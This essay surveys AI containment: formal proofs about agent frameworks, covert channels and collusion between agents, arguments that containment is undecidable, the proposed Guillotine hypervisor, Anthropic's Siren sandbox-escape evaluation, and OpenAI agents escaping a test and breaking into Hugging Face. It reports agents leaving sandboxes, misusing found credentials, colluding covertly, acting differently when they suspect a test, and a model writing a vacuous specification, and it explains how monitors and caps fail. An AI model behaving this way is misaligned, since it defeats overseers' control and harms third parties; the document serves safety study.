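A database rule may release each order only to the customer who placed it, but the rule works only if the software enforcing it has no mistakes. Testers can look for mistakes, but as Anderson objected in 1972, a team that fails to break in hasn't shown that nobody can. A mathematical proof can go further because it covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied this method to the software that carries out an AI agent's requests, and they believe theirs is the first such proof for an agent framework.

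### Three strengths of guarantee

Moon and Varshney rank safety measures by how much their guarantees cover. An empirical guarantee covers only tested inputs. A distributional guarantee extends to other inputs drawn from a distribution stated in advance. A universal guarantee covers every action the AI could request.

They also divide measures into those that act on the AI itself and those that act on the containment layer, their name for the framework software between the AI and the outside world. This layer is roughly the harness.

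| Strongest guarantee | Measures on the AI | Measures around the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Attacks by testers; monitoring of the model's reasoning | Ordinary sandboxes |
| Distributional | Training on human preferences; steering the model's internal activity | None listed |
| Universal | None | Containment verification |

In this scheme, no measure applied to the AI itself can give a universal guarantee, because each depends on something the model has learned. Sandboxes could rate higher in principle, but they rate low today because popular ones rely on kernels that engineers test and audit but don't prove correct. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) notes that a full proof exists for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The paper applies a more modest check to AI sandboxes, using automated logic to search their software for one class of arithmetic mistake.

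### A proof about reading files

In Moon and Varshney's version of PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code, the AI can act only by returning one of four kinds of typed action. Each typed action must fit a fixed form, such as a request to read the file at a given path. The policy lets the agent read files only in its workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist and take only a limited number of steps.

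The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language that checks whether a program meets its written specification. The AI is a procedure in this program with an empty body. Its declaration specifies that it returns an action, but not which one. The proof therefore has to hold for any action of the right form, whether it comes from a well-trained model, a hijacked one or a random-number generator.

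Take the rule about files. Let P(s) mean that, in state s, every path the framework has recorded as read begins with the path of the workspace folder. The proof has to establish two things:

1. P holds in the starting state.
2. If P holds in a state s, and the framework moves from s to s′ in response to any action at all, then P also holds in s′.

The first holds because the record starts empty. For the second, if the action is a request to read a file inside the workspace, the framework adds a path that obeys the rule. If the file is outside, the framework rejects the request and leaves the record unchanged. Other kinds of action don't affect the record of file reads. Since P holds at the start and each step preserves it, P holds after any number of steps.

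The policy applies to what Moon and Varshney call boundary events, which represent the framework's effects on the outside world. A rejected request produces an event with no effect. A rule about the record alone would not be enough, because a faulty framework could read a forbidden file without recording it.

The full proof uses two descriptions of the PocketFlow framework. One is a simple abstract machine that obeys the policy whatever the AI does, and the other describes the framework's operation in detail. Dafny checks that both start in matching states and that every step of the detailed machine corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract one, so the detailed machine also obeys the policy. The check took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each route through the program. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python, the language the framework runs in.

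### What the proof takes for granted

The proof covers only effects that pass through the four kinds of action, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the agent can reach the network or the disk some other way. The proof also assumes that the Python runtime, the kernel and the hardware work correctly, and the detailed model leaves out timing and programs running at the same time. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux kernel flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that for nearly a decade had let programs gain extra privileges. They recommend running a verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox, so the sandbox can limit the damage if something below the framework fails.

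The policy may also permit the wrong thing. The published file rule checks whether a path begins with the workspace's path. As with Cowork's shared folders, this check isn't enough unless some other software first works out where the path really leads. Dafny can't detect this kind of gap, because the program does exactly what the specification requires.

A policy can be satisfied without restricting anything. Moon and Varshney used language models to write specifications and proofs from a template, and used Dafny to check them. In one test, the agent was supposed to read only approved documents, but the template had fields only for file reads and tool calls. When the model writing the specification could see the framework's code, it left the list of tool calls permanently empty. With no calls recorded, the rule that every recorded tool call must be on the allowlist was always true, and nothing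 restricted which documents the agent read. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of the project's quality checks.

The project normally has the model define the safety property without seeing the code. In this case, the model treated each document as a tool call, and the proof restricted which documents the agent could read. Withholding the code helped here, but a person still has to check that a policy means what its users think it means.

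The guarantee is also stronger when the interface permits less. If one of the allowed actions is to run any shell command, a proof that the agent performs only allowed actions rules out very little. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which do much of their work through a shell. PocketFlow also has only four kinds of action, far fewer than a large commercial framework offers, and Moon and Varshney have yet to show that their method works with dozens.

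Other researchers are trying to prove properties of agent skills, the instructions and scripts that agents load. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes that each skill come with evidence that it stays within its declared permissions, which software can recheck whenever the skill loads. People would still decide whether a skill should exist. A sandbox underneath would limit the skill's system calls, but it couldn't check whether a call matched the permissions the operator had approved.

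### Leaks through channels nobody designed

An agent can obey every rule about its actions and still leak what it has read, because it can encode the information in its sequence of permitted actions. Suppose it has legitimate access to a confidential file and can choose among four permitted tools at each step. Anyone who can see which tools it uses could learn up to two bits of information per step, or 200 bits in 100 steps.

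Channels like this exist wherever one program can affect something that another can observe. Lampson's example was the load on a shared computer. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes newer ones inside the processor. A processor's caches hold recently used data, so when two programs share a processor, one can sometimes learn about the other from the traces it leaves there. Engineers built caches to make computers faster, so a list of communication features would not include them.

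Secrecy is harder to prove than the rule about files, which can be checked one step at a time. To prove that a program leaks nothing about a secret, someone has to compare runs with different secrets and show that an observer couldn't tell them apart. The comparison must include everything the observer can measure, such as how long each step takes, but Moon and Varshney's model leaves out timing.

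### Why a small leak can do great harm

When engineers can't close a channel, Lampson's fallback was to cap the information it carries. Schroeder de Witt examines what such a cap achieves when the programs at both ends can plan. He keeps Lampson's setting, in which a service handles a customer's confidential data and the service's owner should receive only the bill. But in his version, the customer can't calculate the bill and can only judge whether it looks plausible.

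If each bill can hide at most C bits and the owner receives n bills, the owner learns at most C × n bits. This bound holds whether or not the programs can plan. Schroeder de Witt accepts it, but his main result is that the bound doesn't limit the harm.

Both the service and the owner are now AI agents with much of the same knowledge, so each can work out which fact in the data the other would consider most important. Game theorists call such an obvious common choice a Schelling point. For example, two friends who agreed to meet in a city but didn't choose a place might both go to the main railway station. The agents don't have to use any of the channel's capacity to agree on which question to answer, so they can use all of it for the answer.

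Suppose the data is a patient's medical record and the most damaging question is whether the patient has a particular disease. If a fraction p of patients have it, the answer contains on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With p at 1 percent, H is about 0.08. A limit of one bit per record sounds extremely strict, but it is about twelve times what the answer requires.

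A signal can also coordinate an action. If two shops use pricing agents, and each agent has calculated that the shops would earn more by raising prices together, a single bit is enough for one agent to signal the other to start. The customers' loss then depends on how far the agents can raise prices, not on how much information they exchanged. Schroeder de Witt traces the idea to Robert Aumann's 1974 work in game theory.

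The older reasoning still works if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The program sending the information doesn't plan.
- The two sides have too little in common for the same harmful fact to stand out to both.
- The channel's remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact.

The third condition often holds when the harm requires a lot of data, as stealing a model's weights does, but it rarely holds for a diagnosis or a loan decision. Schroeder de Witt argues that the channel must carry almost no information about facts like these, and that reducing its capacity isn't enough.

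His paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. He cites studies in which language models tended to settle on the same conventions without discussion, and others in which they hid simple messages in text. Some of this evidence is preliminary. The evidence also suggests that coordination depends on repeated contact and shared material, so two agents that have never interacted may find it much harder to coordinate than the argument assumes. He acknowledges that earlier research had measured leaks by their value to an adversary. He extends the idea to confinement, where the agents themselves choose what to leak.

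Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers should limit the harm that any remaining communication can cause. For the pricing agents, an environment could do this by letting each agent raise a price by at most 2 percent a month. The agents then couldn't raise it faster, even if they signaled each other secretly. But no such limit controls what the service's owner does with a patient's diagnosis.

### Is containment undecidable?

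Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make a more sweeping claim. They argue that nobody can guarantee the total containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. Their argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. It works by contradiction:

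1. Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether a given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if, and only if, T eventually stops.
4. By examining the new program, Harm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so Harm can't exist.

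Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Predicting whether it will do harm would then be at least as hard as predicting this for every program.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on a strict definition of containment. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. By that standard, disconnecting a computer from everything doesn't contain it, because this also prevents harmless actions. The theorem doesn't rule out limits that sometimes block harmless actions, and every sandbox is a limit of this kind.

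Enforcing a limit also doesn't require predicting what a program will do. No software can determine for every program whether it will stop, but any operating system can stop a program after an hour. Similarly, a monitor can wait until the program in step 2 requests its harmful action and then refuse it, without determining in advance whether the program will ever reach that point. The monitor does need to recognize the action as harmful, which is often impossible when the action is giving advice or persuading someone.

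*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, also objects that the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, while engineers want to know about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

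That last suggestion wouldn't suit a coding agent, which has to write and run new programs. But Moon and Varshney don't need it. They put no limit on what the AI can compute, and their proof is about the framework, a single program with four kinds of action. Checking whether a path begins with a folder's name always finishes, even if a superintelligence chose the path.

Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence that could help with epidemics or climate change would have to be unrestricted. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will verify the superintelligence itself, but it isn't an argument against verifying a narrow interface around it. Such an interface may, however, rule out some of the help people want. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that approximate methods might work, with a small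 chance of error.

The theorem is more of an obstacle when an agent has a shell. A shell command can start any program, so no checker can always determine from the command's text what it will do. The operator has to control each effect as it happens, as a sandbox does. A universal guarantee would then require a proof about the sandbox and its kernel, which is a much larger job than a proof about PocketFlow.

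In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AI systems from operations already proved safe and requiring each system to stop after a finite number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such a guarantee would not last if the system could modify itself. He accepts that someone can check one fixed, finite system at one moment, though this may take impractically long. But he argues that no general procedure can determine whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. He grants that boxes and rigid monitors avoid the problem, but says they make the AI less general.

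A containment proof that accounts for every possible action still holds if the AI rewrites itself, but if the AI changes the framework, the proof applies only to the old version. Developers who let an agent update its own framework would therefore need to verify each update before installing it. For PocketFlow, Dafny might do this in only a few seconds, but someone would still have to check that the update hadn't weakened the policy.

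### Guillotine

A stronger boundary could also begin with the hardware. Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues, is a hypervisor, which is software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. It would confine the model itself as well as the code an agent runs, and would treat the model as a possible attacker that might examine its environment for a way to escape.

The design uses two sets of processor cores, one for the model and one for the hypervisor. Each set has its own memory and caches, so information about the hypervisor can't leak to the model through a shared cache. No wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, inspect or change its memory, cut its power, and prevent it from adding executable code to itself.

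The model has no direct access to disks, networks or the graphics processors that do most of its calculations. To use one of these devices, it writes a request in a small area of shared memory and alerts the hypervisor, which checks the request and carries it out if it seems reasonable. The hypervisor can block access to any device and record everything that passes through it. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine systems so that models can't work together to improve themselves, but two models might still communicate through an ordinary website that both can reach.

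Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor's software to be simple enough to verify formally. They point to seL4 and another verified system, mC2, as evidence that this is possible, though laborious. But even a perfect hypervisor would depend on a separate detector to decide when the model is misbehaving. The design includes this detector in the trusted computing base but doesn't specify how it works. Some of the detectors they suggest look for suspicious prompts or dangerous answers, so this part of the boundary would have the same weaknesses as other classifiers.

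If the detector raises an alarm, Guillotine can tighten the model's isolation. There are six levels, from normal operation to the physical destruction of the machines. At the fourth level, the system shuts down all the cores and physically disconnects the power and network cables. The hypervisor's software can tighten the isolation on its own but can't relax it.

Seven administrators can also change the level. Three must agree to tighten it and five to relax it. A model would therefore have to win over five of them to get its restrictions relaxed. It would also need five to prevent tightening, because any three remaining administrators could tighten the restrictions on their own.

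None of this helps if developers run dangerous models on ordinary computers. Mickens and colleagues therefore want laws that require the most dangerous models to run on Guillotine-type systems, along with regular inspections of the hardware. Developers who complied could receive some protection from legal liability.

Guillotine is still a proposal. The 2025 paper reports no prototype and no measurements of speed or cost. Mickens didn't mention a working system in *When AI goes rogue*, a Harvard Gazette interview about the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. He described his group's work as a paper on how to create such software and hardware. Building Guillotine would require new processors and a new verified hypervisor.

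## What safety work on the model achieves and where it stops

Nobody has proved that a language model will behave well on every input, so developers who work on the model aim only to make harmful actions rare. They do this mainly with training, written instructions and classifiers.

### How each method changes the odds

A language model writes its output one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each token that could come next, and the software running the model picks one according to those probabilities. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model that produce the probabilities. Developers can give the model examples of good behaviour to imitate. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they reward the attempts they prefer. After successful training, a model asked to destroy a colleague's backups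 is very likely to refuse and very unlikely to write a delete command, but the probability of the delete command rarely falls to exactly zero.

Always picking the most likely token would remove the randomness, but developers still couldn't test more than a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive. Changing one sentence in a document can alter what the model does with it, and the only practical way to find out whether it does is to run the model. Good test results therefore give only what Moon and Varshney call an empirical guarantee.

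Written instructions usually go in the system prompt, which is text the operator places ahead of the user's request. An operator can write a new rule in minutes, without retraining the model. Training teaches the model to give the system prompt priority, but later text can still override the rule, as with the safety rules of OpenClaw-type agents.

A classifier is a separate model that reads an input, an answer or a proposed action and gives it a score. Ordinary software then blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Classifiers can also inspect what a tool returns before the agent reads it, and a small, fast model is enough for this. Anthropic runs this check as the results arrive, despite the added delay, because a log examined afterwards may show only a successful, authorized request.

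These methods can reinforce each other. If an agent attempts a harmful action in one task out of 1,000 and a classifier misses one such action in ten, only one task in 10,000 should end in harm. That calculation assumes the classifier is no worse at spotting the harmful actions this agent tends to attempt than at spotting harmful actions in general. The assumption failed in Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee, whose request would have looked as legitimate to a classifier as it did to the model.

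### Safety training in agents

A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may carry them out when it runs as an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once developers give it tools, memory and autonomy. Some of the papers study agents built to test computer systems by attacking them. Because the models inside these agents often refuse the same tasks when asked directly, the survey attributes the agents' ability to attack systems to the software around the model.

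One likely reason is that a chat model usually receives a harmful request whole and has to make a single decision about it, while an agent works through a long series of steps, many of which look routine on their own. Most of what an agent reads also comes from files and tools, whereas much safety training has been about what people type. A refusal rate measured in conversation therefore poorly predicts how the same model will act with shell access.

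About half of the attacks in the survey are specific to agents. Roughly two in five either work just as well on the model alone or become more effective when the model is part of an agent. These are shares of published attacks, so they depend on what researchers chose to study and don't measure how often attackers use each kind.

Shahriar and colleagues surveyed defences and found that no single type did well on all of scalability, resistance to attackers, cost and coverage. Stronger protection consistently took more time and more tokens. Most of the defences deal with injection, and few deal with attacks that spread from one agent to another. Some, such as isolation and formal verification, work outside the model, so these limitations don't apply only to training and classifiers.

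### One attempt and a hundred

Resistance to prompt injection is easier to measure than general good behaviour, because a planted instruction either works or doesn't. Anthropic reports that about 0.1 percent of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt after each failure, they succeeded about 5 to 6 percent of the time.

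If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail. With p at 0.001 and n at 100, the formula gives 9.5 percent, which is more than Anthropic measured. At first sight, this suggests that adapting the attacks didn't help.

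The comparison is too imprecise to support that conclusion, because Anthropic gives p only as roughly 0.1 percent. A true value of 0.05 percent would give 4.9 percent after 100 attempts, and 0.15 percent would give 13.9 percent. The measured result fits either a p of about 0.057 percent with no benefit from adapting or a smaller p with some benefit.

The attempts may not be equally likely to succeed either. Suppose that 95 of 100 tasks are immune to the attack, while each attempt on the other five has a 2 percent chance of success. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1 percent. But if the attacker makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 4.3 percent, because the task is usually immune. For an operator running one of the five vulnerable tasks, that chance is 87 percent.

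The next table applies the simple formula to the measured model and to an imaginary one that resists injection ten times as well.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, p = 0.1% | Chance of at least one success, p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If a model becomes ten times as resistant, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts. This helps if each attempt costs the attacker money or risks discovery, but it helps much less if the attacker can plant the same text on thousands of web pages at almost no cost. Operators can also limit attempts, for example by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages.

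Some attacks repeat without further effort from the attacker. Agents increasingly keep notes and other files between sessions, and Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in these files loads again each time the agent starts, which may give the attacker another chance. Repetition also matters when there is no attacker. Anthropic says cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce the behaviour seen in its 2026 incidents because they run many thousands of times and favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles.

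The results for Opus 4.7 come from Anthropic, the model's developer, and cover a single benchmark. Anthropic has since released several newer models, which may resist injection better or worse.

### What an action classifier misses

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's commands. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent, trying to get the job done, goes beyond what the user asked for. It misses about one in six.

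Whether a 17% miss rate is good enough depends on how common overeager actions are and how much harm the missed ones do. If an agent runs 100,000 commands and 100 of them are overeager, the classifier would stop 83 and miss 17. If those 17 are unnecessary file edits, the user may hardly notice. But in the miss rate, deleting a database counts the same as an unwanted edit.

False alarms matter too. Suppose the classifier also blocks 0.4 percent of the 99,900 harmless commands, or about 400. Five out of six blocks would then be mistakes, and if overeager actions became ten times rarer, almost all blocks would be. A user who learns that the alarms are usually wrong may start overriding them without reading them, as users did with approval prompts.

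Anthropic accepts that it can't rely on these measures alone. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic warns customers in its documentation for managed agents that the model's behaviour is not a security control. It also advises them to restrict the agent's network access, because an agent that meets an obstacle on an outside website may try another route that the user never requested.

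### Siren

Tests of injection and overeager actions don't show what a model will do if its sandbox has a hole. Anthropic built an evaluation called Siren to find out, and published the results on 24 November 2026 in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gave Claude models routine jobs in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help with the job. It measures how often an agent tries to leave, which the loss formula separates from how often it succeeds.

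Each scenario has four parts:

1. **A sandbox with a flaw.** There are 26 of these. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* lists the types of isolation as Linux's built-in process separation, Docker containers, gVisor containers and virtual machines. The flaw is a configuration mistake or a publicly known vulnerability.
2. **An ordinary task**, such as routine system maintenance. Some of the tasks are impossible to finish from inside the sandbox.
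3. **Bait outside the sandbox.** This may be an important file, a login credential or an imitation of an internet service.
4. **Text that adds temptation.** It may ask the agent to search thoroughly, stress what is at stake or mention a deadline. It never gives permission to leave.

The researchers chose flaws that were easy to find because they wanted to measure whether a model would use a way out, not whether it could find one. They used Claude to write and test the tempting texts. Other AI models then judged the texts, and the researchers discarded any that seemed unrealistic or could be read as permission. Each weakened sandbox ran inside a second, hardened one with no outside connection, so an agent that got out of the first could do no real damage.

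Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports on a test of six models in more than 1,700 scenarios, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The researchers recorded whether the model looked outside the sandbox or tried to reach something there, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows, which they call misaligned use.

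Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 looked or reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. Their rates of misaligned use were 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Two earlier models had much higher rates of misaligned use, 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. Over 1,700 scenarios, that is 10 to 27 cases for each recent model and nearly 440 for Mythos 5.

Several news reports confused the rate at which models looked or reached outside the sandbox with the rate of misaligned use. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren*, for example, says the 5.5 models left the sandbox in 0.6 to 1.6 percent of cases, but they actually looked or reached outside it more than ten times as often. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) says models "went rogue" in the cases of misaligned use, although it also reproduces Anthropic's announcement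 with the higher figures.

Which rate matters more depends on what lies outside the sandbox. For a credential, the main danger is that the agent will use it, so the rate of misaligned use matters more. For a patient's medical record, reading it is a breach even if the agent does nothing with it. The higher rate is more useful to an operator who wants to know whether the sandbox's boundary will hold.

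The misuse usually involved no wish to cause harm. In a typical case described in Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the agent read a credential it found outside and used it to run a command, after reasoning that its task allowed this. The researchers took such cases as a sign that the model put its task ahead of security.

The wording of a scenario also affected the results. The researchers reran scenarios without deadlines and stated costs, without phrases about searching or permissions, and without any of the tempting text. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*, phrases that urged a wider, more thorough search may have led models to reach outside the sandbox. Some of the 21 to 32 percent may therefore come from models taking a broad instruction literally. That is a milder fault than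 ignoring a known prohibition, but users do write instructions like these.

### Why the newer models did better

Anthropic had added training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, both in the examples they learn from and in some reinforcement learning tasks. Infobae reports that, according to the company, this only partly explains the improvement in Mythos 5.2. Clubic adds that the model's use of things outside the sandbox declined during reinforcement learning, which shows when the change happened but not why.

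Without a full explanation, Anthropic can't assume that the next model will do as well. It now runs Siren on new models before release and uses the results in its release decisions. Starting with Haiku 5.5, it also publishes the results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Siren should reveal a relapse that resembles the behaviour it tests for, but it may miss a new kind of failure.

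### Rules, reporting tools and a filter

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested measures an operator can add without retraining the model. They put six rules and a description of the sandbox in the system prompt. The rules forbid reading the host's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to unapproved destinations. Under the rules, the model must also stop and say so if it lacks access the task requires.

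| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Description of the sandbox and six rules | 68 to 96 percent fewer cases of reaching outside |
| Tool for reporting a flaw in the sandbox | Reaching outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
| The reporting tool and a tool for seeing earlier reports | Recent models reached outside in 1.1 to 10 percent of scenarios |
| Auto mode's classifier | Blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96 to 100 percent of replayed misuse cases |
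| Rules, reporting tools and classifier together | Misaligned use fell to 0 percent for five models and 0.1 percent for Mythos 5 |

With the rules, the recent models reached outside in about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer. Much of what they did without the rules may therefore have happened because nobody had stated the boundary, which an operator can easily do. Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios, according to Clubic. Since the rules cut attempts by at least 68 percent for every model, Mythos 5 must have reached outside in roughly three-quarters of scenarios or more without them. The same rules thus gave much weaker protection with one model than with another, so an operator who changes models would need to test them again.

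O'Rahilly and Kaviani want an agent that finds a flaw in the sandbox to stay inside and report it, and the reporting tool gives it a way to do so. This would also help the sandbox's maintainers, who could then repair the flaw. But a report is useful only if someone reads it, and an agent that can't finish its task may be left waiting.

The classifier's score of 96 to 100 percent and the 83 percent that Anthropic reported for overeager actions measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The researchers tuned the classifier on the same misuse cases they used to test it, so it may do worse on new ones. They also tested it only on shell commands. Some of Claude Code's other tools, including those that read files, don't go through this check.

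A model that shows no misaligned use in 1,700 scenarios could still have a true rate as high as about 0.2 percent on similar scenarios, at 95 percent confidence. Clubic reports that the combined measures also lowered completion rates for two of the models by about nine percentage points on tasks that were possible without leaving the sandbox. The measures apparently led these models to abandon some work that the rules allowed.

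Anthropic says none of these measures replaces a correctly configured and repaired sandbox. They make an agent less likely to use a hole in the sandbox, but the hole is still there for the next agent, or for an attacker who has taken control of an agent.

### Models that suspect a test

The models often recognized that they might be in a test. Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility in its reasoning in 67 percent of scenarios. The four recent models did so in 43 to 67 percent, and the two older models in 29 and 36 percent. The models that mentioned a test more often also misused the bait less.

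There are at least two explanations. The recent models may have behaved better because they thought someone was watching, in which case they might behave worse in real work. Or the same training may have made them both more cautious and more alert to odd situations. The researchers say they can't tell which is right. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), a Russian article, reports O’Rahilly as saying that Claude may respect limits better when it thinks a situation is real. His remark makes the first explanation less worrying, but he was referring to other experiments, so it doesn't settle the question for Siren.

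Counting how often a model mentions a test may also miss cases where it suspects one without saying so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an earlier study in which researchers examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity. In about 29 percent of transcripts, they found signs that the model suspected a test, although its written reasoning didn't mention this.

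More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed software that imitates real working conditions so well that models couldn't reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run in it from real use. It then tested whether three Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5) would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage. But the models could still recognize, to some extent, the scenarios designed to test their safety, where recognition matters most.

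Comparisons between models also need some caution because the choice of scenarios can favor some models over others. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog discusses failure rates from a different project, in which researchers searched for scenarios that made models misbehave. The scenarios often contained details tailored to the models used in the search, so a lower rate for another model might mean only that nobody had found the version that would make it fail. If Siren's temptations happen to suit the older models' weaknesses, that could account for some of the newer models' advantage.

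Anthropic warns that Siren's rates are not estimates of how often models do these things in real use. The scenarios have an easy way out, useful bait and text that encourages the agent to look for it, and most real tasks have none of these. To estimate a real-world rate, an operator would also need to know how often such an opportunity arises. If it arose in one task out of 10,000, an agent that misused it 1 percent of the time would do so once in a million tasks, and one with Mythos 5's rate of 25.8 percent would do so about 26 times. How often opportunities arise depends on how well the operator maintains the sandbox, and Siren doesn't measure their frequency.

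## What happens to the boundary as models become more capable

Siren deliberately built easy ways out into its sandboxes. In real work, whether an agent comes across a way out depends partly on how good it is at finding one. Suppose a sandbox's software contains 20 unknown flaws. An agent that can't find any of them stays inside however often it tries. If its successor can find the easiest two, most determined attempts may succeed, even though the sandbox's code hasn't changed. The chance that an attempt succeeds, s in the formula for escapes, therefore depends on both the agent and the sandbox, so an operator who changes the model has to measure s again.

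A sandbox can also weaken while the agent stays the same, because people keep publishing flaws in its software. Until the operator installs the patch, the agent only has to recognize that a published flaw applies. Limits that work by leaving out a component last longer. For example, a machine with no network connection has no network software in which an agent could find a flaw.

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether models could escape. In March, the University of Oxford and UK AISI published a benchmark. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, leading models escaped from containers with well-known weaknesses but failed the harder scenarios and found no new flaws. In August, a tester at the security company Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking, because GPT-5.6-Cyber had repeatedly escaped. Schneier (2026) agreed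 in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. A virtual machine normally isolates code better than a container does, so the August result is more worrying. But the experiments used different models and tests, so they don't measure how quickly escapes are becoming easier.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case of agents getting past a boundary. According to OpenAI's technical report, it began in an environment where OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. Each agent had its own container and was supposed to work alone. OpenAI intended the boundary to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and record the agents' network activity. The agents still needed software packages, so they could contact an internal service that fetched packages from the internet.

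| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents on the package service | Didn't notice |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team saw some of this activity around that time |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Staff investigated an alert but advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service, which they had already taken over | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
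| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research network | Investigated an alert and connected the agents with Hugging Face |

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July escape, or 54 days counting from the first internet access in May. By then, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report as an account of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

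OpenAI attributes the escape to unexpected cooperation between agents, previously unknown flaws in supporting software, and indirect routes through its network. Its account also includes ordinary design mistakes. The agents could set up their first message board without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login to the package service. On 9 July, the network controls blocked an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the agent then got out through the package service. That service had become part of the trusted computing base, and OpenAI had not protected it accordingly.

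METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. Communication makes a rare discovery much more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding a way out. On average, about one agent gets out if they can't communicate, but if they can, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one finds a way out and all 1,200 can use it.

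### Why the agents kept trying

The agents were looking for answers to their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. According to OpenAI's public summary, many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they mistakenly thought the test would also check how they had found it.

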